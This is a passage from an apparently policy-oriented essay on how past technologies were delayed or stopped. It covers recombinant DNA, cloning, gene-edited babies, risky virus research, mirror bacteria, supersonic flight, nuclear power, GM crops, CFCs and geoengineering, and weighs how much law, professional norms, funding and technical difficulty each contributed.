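Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments. Cook-Deegan found no violations in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says compliance was universal. Time's *Doomsday* compared the appeal for the moratorium to the physicists' call for secrecy in 1939, which the group in Paris had ignored.

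One reason may be that the signatories included Boyer, Cohen and others who led the field, so the people most likely to do the experiments first had agreed to wait. Cheating also offered little reward, because university scientists get credit for an experiment by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a secret weapons laboratory. Five Soviet scientists attended the meeting that ended the halt, and one of them said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. At the time, their government was setting up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop germ weapons. If Soviet military scientists ignored Berg's letter, nobody abroad would have known, so "universal" compliance can only mean compliance by scientists who worked in the open.

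### Asilomar and the rules that followed

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They had hardly any data on the risks, and the experiments that might supply it were among those they had put off. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, promoted the use of weakened bacteria and viruses that would die outside the laboratory, so that an accident would matter less even if nobody knew how dangerous the new DNA was.

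On the last morning the participants voted overwhelmingly for Brenner's statement that "the pause is over" and that work should proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Cohen and James Watson, opposed the full set of recommendations. Both men had signed the letter calling for the halt. Watson wanted to resume work without such detailed restrictions, and Cohen objected to approving a text whose final version he had not seen.

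The halt had lasted seven months, but Irving Johnson of the drug company Eli Lilly called it a two-year moratorium because he counted until the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Both counts are reasonable, because Asilomar allowed most work to resume, but some experiments had to wait for secure laboratories or weakened bacteria.

The 1976 guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of precaution. The lowest level, P1, required only ordinary good practice, while P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. A second scale covered the bacteria. At its middle level, scientists had to use strains so weak that only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

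Some people thought this was too little. On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). The city adopted a temporary halt instead and lifted it early in 1977. Over several years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

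The NIH enforced its rules mainly through funding. It paid for most of the research, so a university that broke the rules could lose its grants. Companies were outside this system but generally followed the rules voluntarily. Cook-Deegan knew of two violations. In 1977 scientists in San Francisco cloned rat genes in a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that an NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They destroyed the bacteria carrying the insulin gene and repeated the experiment with a certified plasmid that was less safe. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without authorisation. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants.

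The NIH substantially relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978. By then scientists had more experience with the technique, and the evidence suggested that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. In a later memoir, Fredrickson complained that the rules had made it harder to find out how large the risks were. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, but scientists still learned during the delay because the rules let them continue with weakened bacteria. They would have learned much less if the halt had stopped all the research.

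LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who sat on the NIH committee, estimates in his foreword to the memoir that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed research by at most two or three years. He helped run the system, so he had some reason to think it did little damage, but the dates support his estimate. Bacteria made human insulin in 1978, and patients could buy it from 1982. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) calls it the first commercial health care product made with the new methods.

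The rules also seem to have affected which team first made human insulin. The Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes a race between three teams, at Harvard, in San Francisco and at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles. The Harvard scientists wanted to use a natural human gene, so they had to work in a high-security laboratory in England, where contamination ruined their work. The City of Hope team, working with the company Genentech, built its gene from chemicals and won the race. The strictest rules did not cover synthetic genes.

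Recombinant DNA research was delayed without any national law. Professional norms caused the first delay, and the NIH's control of funding caused much of the rest. The danger turned out to be small, but that does not show that the halt was a mistake, since nobody knew it in 1974.

### What the Supreme Court said about Canute

Chief Justice Warren Burger compared restraint to Canute's command to the tide in a patent case about an oil-eating bacterium. In 1972 Ananda Chakrabarty, a microbiologist at General Electric, moved plasmids from several bacteria into one, which could then break down several components of crude oil. The Patent Office accepted his claim to the method but rejected his claim to the bacterium itself because it was alive. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could patent it.

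The Patent Office, supported by a campaign group called the Peoples Business Commission, had warned the justices that genetic research in general might spread disease and pollution, reduce genetic diversity and devalue human life. Burger replied that refusing patents would probably not end the research or its risks. Scientists had already done much of it without knowing whether they could get patents, so a decision about patents would not deter them "any more than Canute could command the tides".

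Burger's next sentence undermines much of the comparison. He writes that patents may determine whether research is "accelerated by the hope of reward or slowed by want of incentives", then adds "but that is all", as if a change of speed hardly mattered. But if refusing patents could slow research, the judges had some power over it, whereas Canute's order did not delay the tide at all.

That power may have been considerable. Purohit argues that the decision laid the legal foundations of the biotechnology industry, and says hundreds of other applications were waiting for it. If patents attracted so much work, refusing them would presumably have delayed some of it. Burger's evidence doesn't rule this out, because the earlier scientists could hope for a patent even without a guarantee, and many had public funding.

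It is also hard to say whether patents speed up or slow down the spread of a technology, because they encourage inventors but let them keep everyone else out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody could patent a natural human gene. The ruling made genetic testing spread faster, as other laboratories soon began selling tests for two breast cancer genes that the company Myriad Genetics had controlled.

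Burger made no claim about bans. A ban can threaten researchers with prison, and cutting off grants can leave them without a laboratory, but denying a patent leaves everyone free to do the research. He said the Court was not competent to dismiss the warnings as fantasies or to act on them, and that Congress and the executive should deal with them. Although his opinion compares scientists to the tide, it notes in a footnote that the NIH had set conditions for genetic research in 1976 and relaxed them in 1978. Scientists had mostly obeyed those conditions.

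The four dissenting justices did not defend the warnings. William Brennan wrote for them that the future of scientific research was not at stake. He thought Congress had meant to exclude bacteria from patents and that any change should come from Congress. Burger's line about Canute was a remark about patents that the decision did not depend on and that he qualified at once, though some people quote it as a ruling that nobody can stop a technology.

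### Human cloning

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. To clone an animal this way, scientists replace the nucleus of an egg with the nucleus of a body cell and put the resulting embryo into a surrogate mother. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts.

President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people within days and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Dozens of countries later banned human cloning. The United States never passed a national ban, although some states passed their own, and the Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wants to try needs the agency's permission. In 2005 the United Nations called on governments to prohibit human cloning, but the declaration was not binding and many countries voted against it.

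As far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person. In 2002, a company linked to the Raelians, a religious group that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed that a cloned baby had been born, but it never offered evidence. The grade is therefore "prevented so far", at least for human births. Cloning animals is routine but expensive, and some owners pay about $50,000 to clone a dead dog.

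The bans are probably only part of the explanation. The Chinese scientists who first cloned monkeys by Dolly's method reported in 2018 that they had put 79 embryos into 21 surrogates and got two healthy babies. Few women would accept such odds, and a doctor who offered them would risk dead or disabled children. Demand is also weak. Cook-Deegan could think of no urgent medical reason to clone anybody, and suggested that the main purpose of a ban might be to stop an "egocentric billionaire". Infertile couples have better options, such as donated eggs or sperm.

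Pet cloning suggests what might happen if human cloning became safe. Companies clone pets because some owners badly want a copy of a particular animal, can pay for it, and are allowed to have it made. Some people would feel the same about a dead child. The law has not yet had to stop many of them, because the technique is still too unsafe to tempt them.

### Babies with edited genes

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In the 1980s the NIH's committee said it would not "at present" consider such proposals. Germany made the practice a crime. There was little to stop, because nobody could do it safely or reliably.

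This changed after 2012, when scientists showed that they could use the bacterial system CRISPR to cut DNA cheaply at a chosen place. At a summit in Washington in 2015, the organisers declared that using CRISPR to make gene-edited babies would be irresponsible until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed, but they had no means of enforcing this.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but clinics already had a safe way to prevent a father from passing it on. The edits did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, and may not have reached every cell. A third edited child was born the next year.

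Several foreign scientists knew something of He's plans but did not stop him. Afterwards researchers condemned him almost unanimously, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. In 2018 China had only official guidelines against such work, but in 2021 it made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

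He Jiankui's case shows how voluntary restraint can fail. In 1974 the leading scientists had agreed to wait, and they had little to gain by cheating. By 2018 the tools were so easy to use that an outsider could do the experiment, and he expected it to make him famous. But by the end of 2025 nobody had confirmed any further births from edited embryos. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, and he did not go ahead after his health ministry called it premature.

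The law is now much stricter than the norms were. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. Since late 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to bar the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial of it. This blocks lawful trials but does not make heritable editing a crime.

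Private money entered the field in 2025. Preventive, a San Francisco company, raised about $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio also announced plans to work on embryo editing. Preventive says it will do research first and won't proceed unless the method proves safe. In November, journalists reported that the company had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. That May, three international organisations for cell and gene therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium.

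The companies still face technical problems. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, damages a chromosome, or edits only some of an embryo's cells. Editing also faces strong competition from embryo selection, since most couples at risk of passing on a disease can already make several embryos and choose one without it. If editing becomes reliable, demand may come less from these couples than from parents who want a taller or cleverer child, because selection can increase height or intelligence only slightly.

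A broad ban can also stop something that few people object to. In 1997 Cook-Deegan described women who carry faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. A doctor could move the nucleus of such a woman's egg into a donor's egg, so that her child would avoid the disease these faults cause. This changes the DNA that daughters pass on, so he warned that German law would probably treat it as a crime. Britain chose to license a version of the technique in 2015, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The American budget rule still prevents trials of it.

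Heritable editing has been confined to three known children, and probably delayed as well. Much of this is because editing is technically difficult and parents can choose among embryos instead. But He Jiankui showed in 2018 that someone was willing to proceed despite the difficulty, so the later laws and his prison sentence probably help explain why no other edited children are known.

### Risky virus research

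Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, revealed that they had made versions of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The groups wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics thought the viruses might cause a pandemic if they escaped by accident or were stolen.

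Flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt in January 2012 but kept it up for a year. In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at government laboratories, the United States stopped funding experiments that might make flu or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected about twenty projects, but the NIH soon let roughly half of them continue.

The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a system for reviewing such projects before funding them. By early 2019, the reviewers had approved new bird-flu work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. The pause and the review delayed the two researchers by around four years.

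The pause covered only research that was funded by the American government and met a certain definition, so it did not apply to work with Chinese or private funding. In 2016 the NIH reviewed plans by the EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, and its partners in Wuhan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses. It decided that the pause did not apply, partly because the viruses seemed unlikely to infect people. Many scientists have since disputed that judgement.

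In *Self-Regulation of Science*, Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) list the funding pause among recent events that seem to show scientists can't regulate themselves, though they think the history of the recombinant DNA guidelines shows that scientists can. The two cases may differ in how many people the evidence could persuade. In the 1970s, experiments with weak bacteria could reassure almost everyone. No safe experiment can show how a new flu virus would spread among people, so the two sides learned little during the pause that would settle their argument.

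In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, and an end to that funding in countries such as China and Iran. He gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy, and they missed the deadline. The earlier pause delayed some American-funded work, mainly by withholding money, and had no visible effect on work funded by others.

### Mirror bacteria

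Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead. Nobody has built one, and it would be extremely hard because there is no natural mirror cell to start from.

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, including Nobel laureates, published a warning in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They feared that immune systems would barely detect mirror bacteria, because the body has to cut up a germ's proteins to recognise it, and its enzymes can cut only the normal form. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria either. If a mirror bacterium could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, it might spread through people, animals and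 plants. The group recommended that nobody try to make one, and that funders not pay for such work, unless new evidence showed that the bacterium would be safe.

Some of the authors had wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards one with a government grant but gave up the goal when she learned about the risks. As in 1974, people with the skill to do the work were asking for the halt, but they were asking at a much earlier stage. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, while in 1974 several laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments within weeks.

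Scientists would lose little by giving up mirror cells now. Chemists want mirror molecules because the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer, but they can make small ones without a living cell. Deciding where to stop is harder. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make large mirror proteins much cheaper to produce, but would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Scientists discussed such limits in 2025 at meetings in California, Paris and Manchester. Some want to stop before the ribosome, while others object to giving up useful chemistry because of a distant danger.

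At the end of 2025 the halt was still voluntary, and it is too early to judge its success. Mirror bacteria would not exist yet even if nobody had objected to them, so their absence can't be evidence that the appeal worked. The halt will be tested only if it becomes practical to build them and somebody still wants to.

### What did the holding back

The causes work differently in each case, as this rough comparison shows.

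| Research | Result so far | Law | Professional norms | Funding | Technical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Delayed, by two or three years at most | Very little | Strong | Strong | Low |
| Human cloning | Prevented so far | Many bans | Strong | Some effect | Very high |
| Heritable editing | Confined, probably delayed | Strong since 2018 | Strong, but broken once | Little effect on private firms | High, but falling |
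| Risky virus research | Some projects delayed | Little | Divided | Strong for US grants | Low for experts |
| Mirror bacteria | Too early to grade | None specific | Strong so far | Little money at stake | Very high |

Technical difficulty is the least reliable of these causes, because scientists working on other problems keep reducing it. CRISPR came from the study of how bacteria fight viruses, and nobody developed it to make edited babies. A norm that looks strong while a technique hardly works may break soon after the technique becomes easy.

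Control through funding has weakened for a different reason. The NIH could enforce its rules in 1976 because it paid for most of the research. Walters cites figures showing that American industry spent $6.2 billion on health research in 1986, while the federal government spent $6.8 billion. By 1995 industry was spending $18.6 billion and the government $13.4 billion.

Withholding government money had already failed to stop in vitro fertilisation, because patients would pay for it themselves. American officials refused federal funding for research on it for most of the period after 1980, so private clinics did the research with patients' fees. The clinics kept growing, and officials who disapproved of them had no grants to withdraw. According to Cook-Deegan, a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that refusing to fund the research had deprived the government of its most direct way of influencing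 the field.

The same applies to the threat of professional disgrace. Cline needed his grants and his position to do research, so losing them was a heavy punishment. A company with its own investors doesn't depend on either, and it can hire people who don't mind what other scientists think of them. Stopping such companies depends much more on criminal law, and on whether the countries they might move to have similar laws.

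## Civil technologies stopped or stalled since 1970

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks financial incentives are weaker than people suppose, which matters because the Cnut argument seems most plausible for technologies that can be sold at a profit. She guesses that nuclear energy, genetically modified food and geoengineering are all very valuable, and that worries about safety or ethics have drastically slowed them. We should be careful with such lists, because a technology can also stall without opposition. Grace mentions that Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody tried hard to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though no one was trying to prevent it.

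### Supersonic passenger flight

President Kennedy announced in June 1963 that the United States would subsidise its own supersonic airliner, a day after the airline Pan Am took options on six Concordes. Concorde, a joint British and French project, would carry about 100 people at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound. The American plane was supposed to carry up to 300 at Mach 3. Air friction at that speed produces too much heat for aluminium, so the plane needed a titanium body, which Boeing never found a way to make. Congress ended the funding in 1971.

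An aircraft flying faster than sound makes a sonic boom, a sudden jump in air pressure that sounds like a thunderclap on the ground. In 1964 the government tested booms on Oklahoma City, up to eight a day, until furious residents forced it to stop after six months. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1 over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency imposed the ban because researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom the public would accept, not because it objected to speed itself.

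Some critics suspect another motive. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, claims in *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* that the ban was really meant to protect American manufacturers from Concorde. The Heritage Foundation's *It’s Time to Let Supersonic Flight Soar Again* suggests that it was more about saving face. Officials may well have enjoyed inconveniencing a foreign rival. But the FAA first proposed the ban in 1970, when Congress was still funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, and the complaints about noise in Oklahoma City had been sincere.

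The ban can't be the main reason Concorde failed, because it didn't apply over the Atlantic. Concorde could fly at full speed for most of the way from London to New York, one of the most lucrative routes in the world, and it still struggled to make money. Supersonic flight uses roughly five to seven times as much fuel as ordinary flight, and passengers and cargo could make up only about 6 percent of Concorde's weight, compared with 20 percent for a Boeing 747. Boom Supersonic, which has good reason to blame the ban, puts the round-trip fare at about $20,000 in 2016 dollars and attributes it mainly to poor fuel economy. The company says Concorde made a profit on only one route.

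Airlines had ordered more than 70 Concordes before the 1973 oil crisis, when most cancelled. The manufacturers built 20, of which 14 carried passengers. A crash near Paris in 2000 killed 113 people, demand for air travel fell after the attacks of September 2001, and Concorde retired in 2003. The American rule did not constrain the Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, but the Soviet Union withdrew it in 1978 after 55 scheduled passenger flights and a fatal crash on a test flight.

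There is a better case that the ban stopped smaller aircraft. *Make America Boom Again* (Dourado and Hammond, 2016) argues for lifting the ban, yet concludes that it only contributed to Concorde's commercial failure. Dourado and Hammond think it was probably fatal to private successors, which could have started as business jets and grown as manufacturers learned to cut costs. The jet maker Gulfstream estimated that only a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft were over water. In one survey, most business-jet operators put their chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero if the ban stayed and 50 percent if it was lifted. Sales forecasts in market studies ranged from 180 jets in ten years to 600 in twenty. But several of these studies came from companies that wanted to build the jets, and the operators' survey answers did not commit them to buying.

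Manufacturers had other doubts. According to Air & Space's *Why We Don’t Have an SST*, a Boeing study in the 1990s concluded that a supersonic airliner would have to be as quiet and economical as the best subsonic ones. The magazine calls these goals impossible. NASA was left without an industry partner and ended its own programme in 1998.

The US government is moving to repeal the ban, but it is still in force. An executive order of June 2025 told the FAA to repeal it by 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The FAA missed that date and published a proposal the following summer. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed Mach 1 over land if the boom raised the pressure on the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom was about 18 times as strong, based on the Heritage Foundation's figure.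 Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed a bill with a similar aim in March 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The FAA still has to set rules for noise at take-off and landing. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) adds that the international aviation body doesn't expect to adopt a standard for booms before 2031.

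The proposed limit relies on an effect called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the boom upwards, and if the plane isn't going too fast the boom never reaches the ground. Boom Supersonic's small test aircraft achieved this early in 2025. Dourado and Hammond put the highest speed at which this works at about Mach 1.2 for a plane at 35,000 feet. An ordinary jet cruises at about Mach 0.85, so flying at Mach 1.2 would save just under 30 percent of the cruising time. Boom Supersonic's planned airliner, Overture, is meant to reach Mach 1.7, which would halve the cruising time, but probably only over the sea.

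Overture has no complete engine yet. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022 and three other engine makers weren't interested, so Boom Supersonic is building its own. It first ran the engine's core on 21 November 2026, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). The company counts 130 orders and pre-orders, but UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029* describes the airlines' agreements as conditional. The company's founder, Blake Scholl, admits that the 2029 target may slip by a year or two. The engine makers' refusal is a bad sign for demand, though they decided when the ban looked permanent.

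The ban limited civil supersonic flight to routes over the sea and may have delayed small supersonic jets by decades. Even over the sea, supersonic flight could have continued only with a much more economical aircraft.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear reactors produced about 17.5 percent of the world's electricity in 1996, their highest share, and about 9 percent in 2024. Their share fell even though their output reached a record that year, because the world's total electricity production had more than doubled since 1996.

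In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission forecast that nuclear power would supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites this forecast and attributes the shortfall to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it says tightened the rules until new plants became uneconomical. The essay also argues that American regulation held back research elsewhere, since countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970.

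Regulation is only part of the explanation. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, many of them before the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it in ten years. After the oil crisis it grew less than half as fast, so the utilities no longer needed all the plants they had ordered, and high interest rates made the plants expensive to finance.

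Cost and regulation are hard to separate because regulatory delay raises costs. Suppose a plant needs $5 billion of work, and the owner pays for it in equal instalments at the end of each year with money borrowed at 10 percent. If the work takes five years, the debt when the plant opens is about $6.1 billion. If it takes 12, the debt is about $8.9 billion. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes to plants that were already half built, and many took more than ten years to finish. The changes also added work, which raised costs further.

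Protest against nuclear power was most effective where voters got a direct say or a serious accident had just happened. Austria finished a reactor at Zwentendorf, but 50.5 percent of voters in a 1978 referendum decided against switching it on, and it has never run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. Germany argued for decades about giving up nuclear power and made its final decision to do so after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. It shut its last three reactors in April 2023.

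Countries that faced the same physics did very differently:

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity, 2000 | Share, 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | about 76% | about 67% | Built most of its reactors in one programme after 1974 |
| South Korea | about 41% | about 32% | Kept building |
| United States | about 20% | about 18% | Kept old plants, finished few new ones |
| Japan | about 34% | about 9% | Shut all its reactors after 2011, has restarted some |
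| Germany | about 31% | 0% | Closed them all |
| China | about 1% | about 5% | Builds more than anyone else |

France had protests too, some of them violent, but the government and a single state-owned utility made the decisions and repeated a few standard designs. South Korea also repeated its designs, and its companies later built four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. China usually finishes a plant in five to seven years. So reactors don't have to be as expensive as they are in America.

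But China's experience also suggests that regulation is not all that holds nuclear power back. Its government wants reactors and can override most objections, yet the country gets several times as much electricity from wind and solar power, which are cheap and quick to install. Between 2005 and 2024, the world started up 104 reactors and closed 101. China started up 51 of them and closed none, so the rest of the world had a net loss of 48.

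Governments have become keener on nuclear power since Russia's invasion of Ukraine made gas expensive, and technology companies want it for their data centres. In 2025 Belgium repealed its planned exit from nuclear power. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island was closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but its owner now plans to restart it, and Microsoft has agreed to buy the power. More than 30 countries have promised to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. That would take about 30 gigawatts of extra capacity a year, which is roughly what the world added in its best years in the mid-1980s and far more than it has added for most of this century.

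Nuclear power stalled without a worldwide ban. National bans ended it in a few countries. In most others, slow growth in demand, expensive construction and stricter rules all delayed it, and I doubt anyone can say exactly how much each contributed.

### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified soya, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996. Most of these crops survive a particular weedkiller or make their own insecticide. By 2024 farmers were growing modified crops on about 210 million hectares, four fifths of them in the United States, Brazil and Argentina. The European Union had less than 0.1 percent of that area.

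Companies needed authorisation to sell genetically modified crops in Europe, and governments granted no new authorisations between 1998 and 2004, although no European law banned the crops outright. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay was unjustified. Approvals for imports resumed, but growing the crops remained difficult, and since 2015 any EU member state has been able to opt out of growing them. More than half have done so. The only modified crop that European farmers still grow is an insect-resistant maize authorised in 1998, and nearly all of it is grown in Spain and Portugal.

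Some European farmers wanted these crops. The maize resists the corn borer, a caterpillar that badly damages crops in Spain, and Spanish farmers at one time planted the modified variety on about a third of their maize land. Farmers further north have less trouble with the insect and grow little soya or cotton, so they gave up less than Americans would have. The strongest resistance came from shoppers. The first modified soya reached Europe in 1996, just as the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, and the public had little trust in official assurances about food. Supermarkets soon removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

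European livestock nevertheless eat a great deal of genetically modified soya. The EU imports around 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, mostly from countries where nearly all soya is modified. The restraint therefore limited the growing of modified crops much more than their use.

It also affected farmers outside Europe. In 2004 the American company Monsanto shelved a wheat modified to resist weedkiller, largely because farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse all North American wheat. Soya went mostly into animal feed, where few customers noticed it, but people eat wheat as bread. No country approved a modified wheat until Argentina did in 2020.

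The EU is now relaxing its rules for gene-edited crops. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the law on older modified crops also covered gene-edited plants, even if the edit only made a small change that could have occurred naturally. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt plants with a limited number of such changes from most of that law. Seed would still need a label, but food would not. The exemption excludes plants edited to tolerate weedkillers and plants with genes from unrelated species, so it would not apply to the modified crops grown widely in the Americas since 1996.

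### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were profitable and useful, and they seemed harmless. Manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and by the late 1980s were making about a million tonnes a year. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy ozone, the gas that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

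The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required rich countries only to halve their production of CFCs by the end of the century. This would not have been enough, because the main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years and would have kept building up in the air even at half the old rate of production. But the treaty let members tighten the limits as evidence came in, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Every country has joined, and members have phased out about 99 percent of the production and use of the chemicals the treaty controls.

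The prospect of a ban on CFCs helped to create the substitutes that made the ban bearable, although people often say the ban was easy because substitutes were already available. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and CFCs were cheaper. In 1986, with regulation likely again, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years. The ban was also easier because DuPont and a few other companies made most of the world's supply and could expect to sell the replacements.

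The treaty also dealt with the race argument. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty, so a country could not stay out and sell cheap CFCs to members. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators, joined in 1992. Rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Under these terms, a country had more to lose by staying out than by joining.

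Some producers cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of the banned gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. Instruments on the other side of the world had detected the cheating because CFC-11 mixes through the whole atmosphere, but the use of most technologies can't be detected from so far away.

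This is the clearest case so far of people giving up a technology, although they only had to replace a chemical and could keep their refrigerators. Many of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 members agreed to phase those down as well.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight into space. The best-known method would spread fine particles in the stratosphere, much as a large volcano does. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so. Some estimates put the cost of a modest programme at a few billion dollars a year, which many governments could afford.

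Scientists at Harvard wanted to release up to two kilograms of chalk-like dust from a balloon and measure how it behaved. Their first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any dust. Environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the project's advisory committee recommended a halt. Harvard ended the experiment in 2024. That year the city council of Alameda, California, stopped researchers from spraying sea salt into the air to study how to brighten clouds.

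Two kilograms of dust could not have harmed anybody. Opponents objected to what the experiment might lead to, and to scientists taking the first step without asking. They also feared that governments would cut emissions less if they thought there was another way to cool the planet. Supporters replied that a future government might use the method in a crisis even if nobody had studied it, and that it would be better to know the side effects first. This is an unusual case of Collingridge's dilemma, because the protesters were trying to stop the research that would supply the missing knowledge.

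Governments have since begun to pass bans. Mexico announced one in 2023, after an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide there without permission. Tennessee banned the practice in 2024, and Florida followed in 2025 with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Some supporters of the state laws were worried about "chemtrails", poisons that a conspiracy theory falsely claims aircraft are already spraying.

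*Muddling Along* claims that opposition has prevented even research on geoengineering. This was an exaggeration when the paper was published, because scientists had been studying the idea with computer models for years, and it is less true now. In 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to research that includes small outdoor experiments. Make Sunsets sells "cooling credits" to pay for its balloons, though the amounts they release are far too small to affect the climate. Stardust, an Israeli-American company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own particles, which it hopes governments will pay to use.

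Protest has delayed outdoor experiments and moved some of the work from universities that publish their results to companies that may not. But protest probably doesn't explain why nobody has cooled the planet. One country's cooling would affect all the others, and no government has yet wanted to pay for the whole programme and answer to everyone it harmed.

### Which restraints lasted

The ban on CFCs has lasted because hardly anybody wants them back. Austria's reactor has stayed off for almost fifty years, partly because the country has plenty of hydroelectric power and can buy electricity from its neighbours, some of it nuclear. Belgium dropped its nuclear phase-out when gas prices rose. Europe restricted genetically modified crops for a generation and is now lifting the limits on those most like ordinary plants.

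A government can repeal a ban much faster than an industry can recover. When American companies returned to building reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the two units entered service in 2023 and 2024, seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of $14 billion. France had once built reactors faster than almost anyone, but the one it began at Flamanville in 2007 took 17 years to connect to the grid. Both projects used new designs, which caused some of the trouble, but many of the engineers, welders and suppliers who had built the earlier plants had also retired or moved on. A halt meant to be temporary can therefore last for years after people change their minds. Whether that delay is harmful or gives useful extra protection depends on whether the technology turns out to be good.

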